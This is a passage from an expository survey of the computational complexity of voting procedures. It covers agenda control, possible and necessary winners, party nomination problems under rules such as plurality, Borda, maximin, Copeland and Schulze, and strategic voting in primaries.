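Real agendas are not random, and some parliaments, for instance, put the most extreme proposal first and the status quo last, so the figures may differ there. The experiments also left out the possible-winner problem, because PrefLib has only a very restricted kind of incomplete ballot. They therefore don't show how often the NP-complete cases are hard in practice.

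### The two-stage majoritarian rule

The amendment procedure can give inconsistent results when candidates withdraw. Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, illustrate this with a set of majority results that three voters with the rankings adcb, badc and cbda would produce:

- a beats c and d.
- b beats a and d.
- c beats b.
- d beats c.

With the agenda d, c, b, a, the amendment procedure elects b when all four candidates stand. If d withdraws, c beats b and then a beats c, so a wins. Candidate a also wins if only a and d stand.

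Horan and Sprumont propose the **two-stage majoritarian rule**, under which this cannot happen:

1. Strike out every candidate who loses a head-to-head contest to a candidate earlier on the agenda.
2. Elect whichever remaining candidate comes last on the agenda. This candidate beats everyone else who remains, since otherwise it would not have survived the first stage.

With the agenda a, b, c, d, candidate a eliminates c and d. Candidate b remains because it beats a, so b wins. It also wins if d withdraws or if only b and d stand.

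An early place on the agenda is an advantage under the two-stage rule, because the last candidate wins only if no other candidate beats it. Under the amendment procedure a late place is better, since the first candidate has to beat every other candidate to win.

Yang (2023), in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*, proved that the possible-winner problem is NP-complete for this rule and the necessary-winner problem is in P, as for the successive procedure. Candidate c fails to win if an earlier candidate beats it, or if no earlier candidate beats some later one. In both cases, we can check one rival at a time, placing it as high as possible on every ballot.

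To show that possible winners are hard to find, Yang puts c first on the agenda, followed by a candidate q and then many others. Each of these later candidates beats everyone before it except perhaps q, so c wins only if q beats all of them but loses to c. Each partial vote ranks some later candidates above c and leaves open where q stands relative to them and c. Placing q above any of those candidates also places it above c, and c beats q only if this happens on at most k ballots. Choosing these ballots so that q gets the support it needs against every later candidate is the Set Cover problem, in which k sets must cover all the elements.

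The difficulty can depend on c's place on the agenda. If c is last under the two-stage rule, we only have to test whether c can avoid losing any head-to-head contest, and Konczak and Lang's count for Condorcet winners does this with a small change. The table shows what is known about the possible-winner problem when the agenda is fixed:

| Procedure | In P if c is | NP-complete if c is |
|---|---|---|
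| Successive | First | Last but one |
| Amendment | First or second | Third |
| Two-stage majoritarian | Last | First, or last but one |

Yang left open the case in which c is last under the successive procedure. The hard cases in the table remain hard even when each vote leaves only a few pairs of candidates undetermined. Four pairs per vote are enough for the successive procedure, and for the two-stage rule if c is first. Eight are enough for the amendment procedure.

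### When the agenda is open

Now suppose the ballots are complete but the chair has not yet set the agenda. For voting trees, including the amendment procedure, whether a candidate can win depends only on the **majority graph**, which has an arrow from x to y whenever a majority prefers x to y. Candidate c can win in some tree exactly when you can reach every other candidate from c by following arrows.

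In the four-candidate example, c beats only b, but b beats a and a beats d, so the path c → b → a → d reaches every candidate. The chair can make c win by reversing this path to get the agenda d, a, b, c, where a beats d, b beats a and c beats b. Since d also beats c, the path forms a cycle, and the chair can make any of the four candidates win by starting the agenda at a different point.

If no path leads from c to some candidate, c cannot win in any tree. Every candidate that c cannot reach beats c and all the candidates c can reach, since otherwise c could reach that candidate too. Only another unreachable candidate can therefore eliminate an unreachable one, so one of them always wins.

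The successive procedure gives the chair at least as much power as the amendment procedure. Yang (2025) notes in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* that any candidate who can win under the amendment procedure with some agenda can also win under the successive procedure with some agenda. The reverse is not true. With the rankings cab, acb and bca, c wins under the amendment procedure whatever the agenda, but a can win under the successive procedure.

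Bredereck and colleagues measured this power in 135 PrefLib elections with an odd number of voters. The table shows the average share of losing candidates that a suitable agenda could turn into winners:

| | 3 or 4 candidates (108 elections) | 5 or more candidates (27 elections) |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Amendment | 0% | 3.5% |

The zero means that each of the 108 small elections had a Condorcet winner.

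If the ballots are incomplete as well, c wins under every completion and every voting tree exactly when c is a necessary Condorcet winner, which is easy to check. Deciding whether c can win under some completion and some tree is NP-complete for weighted votes, even with three candidates. In the proof by Lang and colleagues, one rival is certain to beat c, so c can win only if the other rival eliminates this one first. An open agenda allows that order, but the weighted votes must still split evenly to produce the pairwise results c needs. Lang and colleagues conjectured that the problem is also NP-hard when votes count equally, but couldn't prove it.

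They suggest a fast test that uses only the head-to-head results that are already certain. It starts with c and repeatedly adds every candidate who loses, or might still lose, to someone already reached. If the search does not reach everybody, c cannot win. Even if it does, c may have no chance, because there may be no set of rankings that produces all the results the search relied on. But if chains of wins that are already certain lead from c to everybody, then some tree elects c however the rankings are completed.

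For a fixed tree, a similar shortcut can greatly overstate the number of possible winners. Suppose a single voter has said only that a is above b₁, ..., bₙ, and the agenda starts with a against c. The shortcut counts all n + 2 candidates as possible winners. But b₁ can win only if c beats a and b₁ beats c, which would require the voter to rank b₁ above a. The same is true of the other b's, so only a and c can win.

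On random elections with 4 to 32 candidates and 3 to 11 voters, the shortcut took less than a millisecond and its lists were only slightly too long on average. Checking the lists exactly with an integer program took about 30 seconds for the largest elections.

### Balanced trees

An open agenda lets the chair protect a weak candidate. In the four-candidate example, c wins by entering only the last contest, against the one rival it can beat. Lang and colleagues therefore also consider balanced trees, in which the number of contests a candidate must win to be elected differs by at most one between any two candidates. With four candidates, the winner must win two contests, so c cannot win, but a and b still can.

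Finding a path from c to every other candidate is no longer enough, because it doesn't ensure that the contests fit together in one tree. With eight candidates, c must win three contests. Its first opponent has won none, its second has won one and its third has won two. The third opponent must have eliminated somebody who had already won a contest. All seven rivals have to fit into this pattern, and a rival who eliminates candidates in one part of the tree cannot do so in another.

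Trying every bracket soon becomes impractical too, because there are 315 balanced brackets for eight candidates and more than 600 million for 16. With weighted incomplete ballots, the problem is NP-complete for three candidates, since every tree with three candidates is balanced. For complete ballots, Lang and colleagues left the question open in 2011. They cite a proof by Virginia Vassilevska Williams that the problem is NP-complete if the organiser is not allowed to pair certain candidates.

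Vassilevska Williams also found cases in which a suitable bracket always exists and a computer can construct it in polynomial time. In one case, the candidate beats at least as many others as each candidate who beats her. In the example, a and b meet this condition, but c does not, because she beats only one rival and loses to a, who beats two.

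## What if parties first choose their nominees?

In many elections, voters choose among nominees whom the parties have already picked. A party may still replace a nominee who polls badly. In Poland's 2020 presidential election, Civic Platform replaced the winner of its primary, Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska, with Rafał Trzaskowski, who lost. In 2024 the US Democrats replaced Joe Biden with Kamala Harris, who also lost.

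Faliszewski, Gourvès and colleagues, in *How Hard Is It for a Party to Nominate an Election Winner?*, introduced a model of such choices in 2016. Every candidate belongs to one party, and the parties know every voter's full ranking of all the candidates. Each party nominates exactly one of its members, and the voters rank the nominees in the same order as before. There are two problems:

- **Possible President:** can the other parties choose their nominees so that c wins?
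- **Necessary President:** does c win whomever the other parties nominate?

A party with several potential nominees can ask about each of them in turn, so we can assume that c's party has already settled on c. Suppose there are two other parties, A with candidates a₁ and a₂, and B with b₁ and b₂. Seven people vote under plurality:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | c a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ |
| 2 | b₁ a₁ a₂ b₂ c |
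| 2 | a₁ b₂ b₁ a₂ c |

Each voter chooses the nominee who comes first in her ranking:

| Nominees | Votes for c | Votes for A's nominee | Votes for B's nominee | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a₁, b₁ | 3 | 2 | 2 | c |
| c, a₁, b₂ | 3 | 4 | 0 | a₁ |
| c, a₂, b₁ | 3 | 0 | 4 | b₁ |
| c, a₂, b₂ | 3 | 2 | 2 | c |

Candidate c is a possible president but not a necessary one. If party A nominates a₁, B's choice of nominee decides whether c or a₁ wins, although B loses either way.

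Here we know the voters' rankings but not who is standing, whereas in the original possible-winner problem the candidates are known and the rankings may be incomplete. When new candidates turn up after the vote, their places in the rankings are unknown too. In the original problem, we can also complete each ballot without affecting the others, but a single nomination can affect every ballot at once. In the example, the second group votes for a₁ only if B nominates b₂, and the third group votes for b₁ only if B nominates b₁, so the two groups can't both vote this way in the same election.

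If there are only a few parties, a computer can try every combination of nominees. Four rival parties with ten potential nominees each have 10,000 combinations. But 40 rival parties with two potential nominees each have more than a trillion.

### Why plurality is no longer easy

Plurality is one of the two scoring rules for which the possible-winner problem with incomplete ballots is easy. But Faliszewski and colleagues proved that when parties first choose their nominees, Possible President is NP-complete and Necessary President is coNP-complete under plurality. Both results hold even if no party has more than two potential nominees.

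We can prove both with one reduction from satisfiability. Each variable p becomes a party with two candidates, "p is true" and "p is false", so choosing the nominees sets every variable to true or false. Candidate c and a rival, d, are each the only candidate in their party. Five voters rank c first and four rank d first. For each clause, we add two voters who rank the candidates for its three conditions at the top and d directly below them.

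For example, take the clause "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". If at least one of these three candidates is a nominee, the clause's two voters choose one of them. If none is, both voters choose d.

1. If the nominations make every clause true, d stays at four votes. We can assume that each condition appears in at most two clauses, since satisfiability is still NP-complete in that case. No condition's candidate then gets more than four votes, and c wins with five.
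2. If the nominations make some clause false, d gets at least six votes and c loses.

Candidate c is therefore a possible president exactly when the formula can be made true, and candidate d is a necessary president exactly when it cannot.

The flow network for plurality fails here because the ballots are no longer independent. If a party nominates "p is true", that candidate becomes available to the voters of every clause that contains this condition, and "p is false" disappears from all the other ballots.

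Misra, in *Parameterized Complexity of Party Nominations*, uses a similar construction to show that having few parties does not help much. She starts from a problem where every element has a colour and one element of each colour must be chosen so that every set on a list contains at least one chosen element. Each colour becomes a party and each element a candidate. Candidates c and d start with equal numbers of votes, and each set has a voter who ranks the set's elements first and d next. Candidate c can win only if the nominees keep all these votes away from d. This proves that the problem is W[2]-hard for the number of parties, which rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm under an even weaker assumption than W[1]-hardness does.

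Possible President stays NP-complete under plurality even if voters and candidates are points on a line and each voter prefers closer candidates. But the problem is in P if each party's candidates are next to each other on the line. A nominee's votes depend only on the nearest nominee on each side, and here those two always come from the neighbouring parties, so an algorithm can work through the parties from left to right.

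Necessary President on a line is in P, however the parties are arranged. To make c lose to a rival, we only need to choose the nominees next to c and next to that rival, then check that every remaining party has a candidate outside the gaps between these two and their neighbors.

### Elections with only a few voters

If there are n voters, at most n nominees can get votes under plurality. A computer can try every choice of these nominees, which takes polynomial time for a fixed n. Under other rules, even three or four voters can be enough to make the problem hard. Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025), in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*, classified Possible President by the number of voters for Copeland and maximin, requiring c to win alone:

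| Voters | Copeland, a tie worth less than one point | Copeland, a tie worth one point | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NP-complete | P | P |
| 3 | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

All the NP-complete cases are hard even if no party has more than two candidates.

Maximin is easy with three voters because c can then win alone only by beating every other nominee. Suppose c wins alone but has only one supporter in its worst contest. Every rival must then have no supporters in its worst contest, so all three voters prefer some other nominee to that rival. Starting from any rival, we can move repeatedly to a nominee whom everyone prefers. Unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle, so we end up at c. All three voters therefore prefer c to every rival, which contradicts the assumption. To solve Possible President, we therefore only need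 to check that every other party has a candidate whom c beats.

With four voters, c can win without beating any rival head to head. Suppose the voters rank four rivals wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy. Then w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, each by three votes to one, so every rival has only one supporter in its worst contest. If two voters put c first and two put c last, c has two supporters in every contest and is the only winner. Whether c wins therefore depends on how its rivals do against each other, and Schlotter and Cechlárová use this to encode satisfiability.

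If there are few parties, the problem is easier under maximin than under Copeland. Under maximin, a single opponent is enough to keep a rival's score below c's. The fixed-parameter algorithm tries every way of choosing, for each rival party, which other party will supply that opponent. With six parties, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 assignments. For each one, the algorithm removes the candidates who do not fit and checks whether every party still has a suitable nominee.

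Under Copeland, a nominee's score depends on all its contests, and Possible President is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of parties, even with four voters. If the number of voters is not limited, a simpler proof reduces from Multicolored Clique. Each colour becomes a party and each node a candidate, so the parties pick one node of each colour. Candidate c beats a dummy and ties with every node. Two nodes tie if they are linked, and otherwise one beats the other. If a tie is worth less than a win, c wins alone when all the nominated nodes are linked to each other. If two of them are not linked, some nominated node has a win and no defeats, so it scores at least as high as c.

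*Strategic candidate nomination* (Schlotter, 2025) suggests that the maximin algorithm could lead to practical tools for smaller elections. The algorithm is more useful when each party can choose from hundreds of people. If c faces five parties with 20 potential nominees each, a computer can try all 3.2 million combinations. Any such tool would also need every voter's ranking of all the potential nominees, which polls are unlikely to provide.

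### Schulze voting

The Schulze rule, which the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties have used, also counts indirect victories. A path from x to y is a chain of head-to-head wins that starts at x and ends at y, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. If there is no path from x to y, the strength is zero. Candidate c wins if, for every rival, the strongest path from c to the rival is at least as strong as the strongest path back.

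Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026) found that both problems take linear time with two voters. One nominee then beats another only if both voters prefer her, so candidate c wins or ties exactly when no nominee is above c on both ballots. Candidate c is therefore a possible president if every other party has a member whom at least one voter does not rank above c. She is a necessary president if no member of another party is above her on both ballots.

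With three or more voters, Possible President is NP-complete and Necessary President is coNP-complete. The proof for Possible President with three voters builds a long path from candidate c to a candidate who beats c, and c can win only if the nominees complete this path.

The first half of the path has two routes for each variable. To complete one route, parties must nominate two candidates who share their parties with the two copies of "p is true". The other route does the same for "p is false". Once the parties complete a route, they can no longer nominate the copies of its condition. In the second half, the path must pass through at least one condition of every clause, so it can reach the end only if the remaining conditions make the formula true.

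For three voters, Cechlárová and colleagues give a fixed-parameter algorithm for Possible President, with the number of parties as the parameter. After removing every candidate whom all three voters prefer to c, the algorithm only has to find nominees whom c can reach by some path. It tries every way to arrange the parties in a tree of wins that starts at c. With eight voters, Possible President is W[1]-hard for the same parameter, so a fixed-parameter algorithm is unlikely to exist.

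### When c must win against every choice

Sometimes the other parties care mainly about stopping c. Opposition parties coordinated their nominations against the governing party in Hungary in 2022 and against President Erdoğan in Turkey in 2023, both times without success. Necessary President asks whether c would survive any such plan. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, settled its complexity for several rules, counting a shared win as a win. The results differ from those for incomplete ballots:

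| Rule | Necessary winner, incomplete ballots | Necessary President |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | P | P |
| Maximin | P | P |
| Copeland | coNP-complete | P |
| Plurality and k-approval, fixed k | P | coNP-complete |
| Veto | P | coNP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The problem is easy under Borda because we can choose each party's nominee separately. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every nominee ranked below her. Nominating another candidate x therefore changes a rival w's lead over c by the number of voters who prefer w to x minus the number who prefer c to x. Each remaining party can nominate whoever makes this difference largest.

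In the seven-voter election, a₁ leads c by one point head-to-head. Nominating b₁ adds 5 − 3 = 2 points to that lead, and nominating b₂ adds 7 − 3 = 4. So b₂ is the worse nominee for c, with a₁ winning by five points.

The same approach works for Copeland. When rankings are complete, we know the result of every head-to-head contest before the parties choose, whereas one completion of an incomplete ballot can affect several contests. For maximin, we also fix the opponent z against whom c has the fewest supporters. Each remaining party then only needs a nominee against whom w has more supporters than c has against z.

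Under plurality, the effect of one nomination can depend on the others. If a voter ranks x first, y second and c third, nominating x loses c that vote, and nominating y as well has no further effect on c. Necessary President is therefore coNP-complete even when no party has more than two candidates. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of different rankings among the voters, but W[2]-hard in the number of parties. Under ranked pairs, the problem is hard even with 12 voters and at most two candidates per party.

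### What the parties would choose

Faliszewski, Kazmierowski and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections*, argue that solving these two problems may not give a party enough information. There may be no necessary president, and a possible president may need help from rivals who have no reason to give it. They therefore treat the parties as players in a game and look for **Nash equilibria**, which are combinations of choices where no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

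In the seven-voter election, suppose A and B each want to win, but would rather lose to each other than to c. If they nominate a₁ and b₁, c wins, so A does better by switching to a₂, because b₁ then wins. If they nominate a₂ and b₂, c wins again, and A can win by switching to a₁. The other two combinations are equilibria, because any switch by one party would elect c. So c is a possible president but does not win in any equilibrium.

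### Strategic voting in primaries

In a primary, voters choose a party's nominee, and they may vote with the general election in mind. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov, 2026) studies primaries followed by a general election, with plurality and a fixed tie-breaking order at both stages. In its example, four voters stand at 0, 4, 6 and 10 on a line and prefer closer candidates. One party's candidates are *a* at 10 and *b* at 6, and the other's are *c* at 4 and *d* at 0. Ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet.

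At first, the voters at 6 and 10 vote for b and a in one primary, and the voters at 0 and 4 vote for d and c in the other. The ties go to a and c, and c wins the general election by three votes to one. The voter at 10 can get a result she likes better in two ways:

- She can vote for d in the other party's primary. Candidate d then beats c, b wins the first primary with a single vote, and b beats d by three to one.
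- She can vote for b in the first primary instead of her favourite, a. Candidate b then ties with c in the general election and wins on the tie-break.

The first tactic is called hostile crossover. In 2022, thousands of Democrats in Colorado reportedly re-registered as unaffiliated to vote against Lauren Boebert in the Republican primary, which she won.

In a single plurality election, a voter who knows how everyone else will vote can find her best ballot by trying each candidate. With primaries, her votes also determine who stands, and the effect of one nominee on the result depends on who the other nominees are. Cleveland and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a voter can get a result that is worth at least a given value to her.

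The proof resembles the one for Possible President under plurality. A single voter decides the primary for every variable, and each clause has a voter in the general election who supports a rival unless one of the clause's conditions is a nominee. The proof requires many parties and a voter who takes part in many primaries. If the number of parties is fixed or each voter may take part in only one primary, a voter can find her best vote in polynomial time.

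Sometimes the voters never settle on a set of votes. Suppose four people vote only in the general election, with the rankings wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy used earlier. One party chooses between w and y, and the other between x and z. Each party's primary has a single voter, who wants her party to win. If the nominees are w and x, w wins, so the second party's voter switches to z, who beats w. The first party's voter then switches to y, who beats z. The second switches back to x, who beats y, and the first returns to w. There is therefore no equilibrium in which each primary voter sticks to one choice.

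Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Cleveland and colleagues let only some voters act strategically, to exclude trivial equilibria in which everyone backs the same candidate and no single voter can change the result. The question is then whether there is a set of votes in which no strategic voter can do better by changing her vote. Even checking whether a given set of votes meets this condition is coNP-complete, because it requires ruling out every better vote for each strategic voter.

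If parties hold their primaries one after another, voters can react to earlier results. Each primary can then add another "there is" or "for all" to the question of whether a voter can guarantee a good outcome, as happens when supporters and opponents of c vote in turn. With no limit on the number of primaries, deciding whether a voter can guarantee a good outcome is PSPACE-complete. It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which every voter's plan remains her best reply after any earlier results. For any fixed number of primaries, both problems are in a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.
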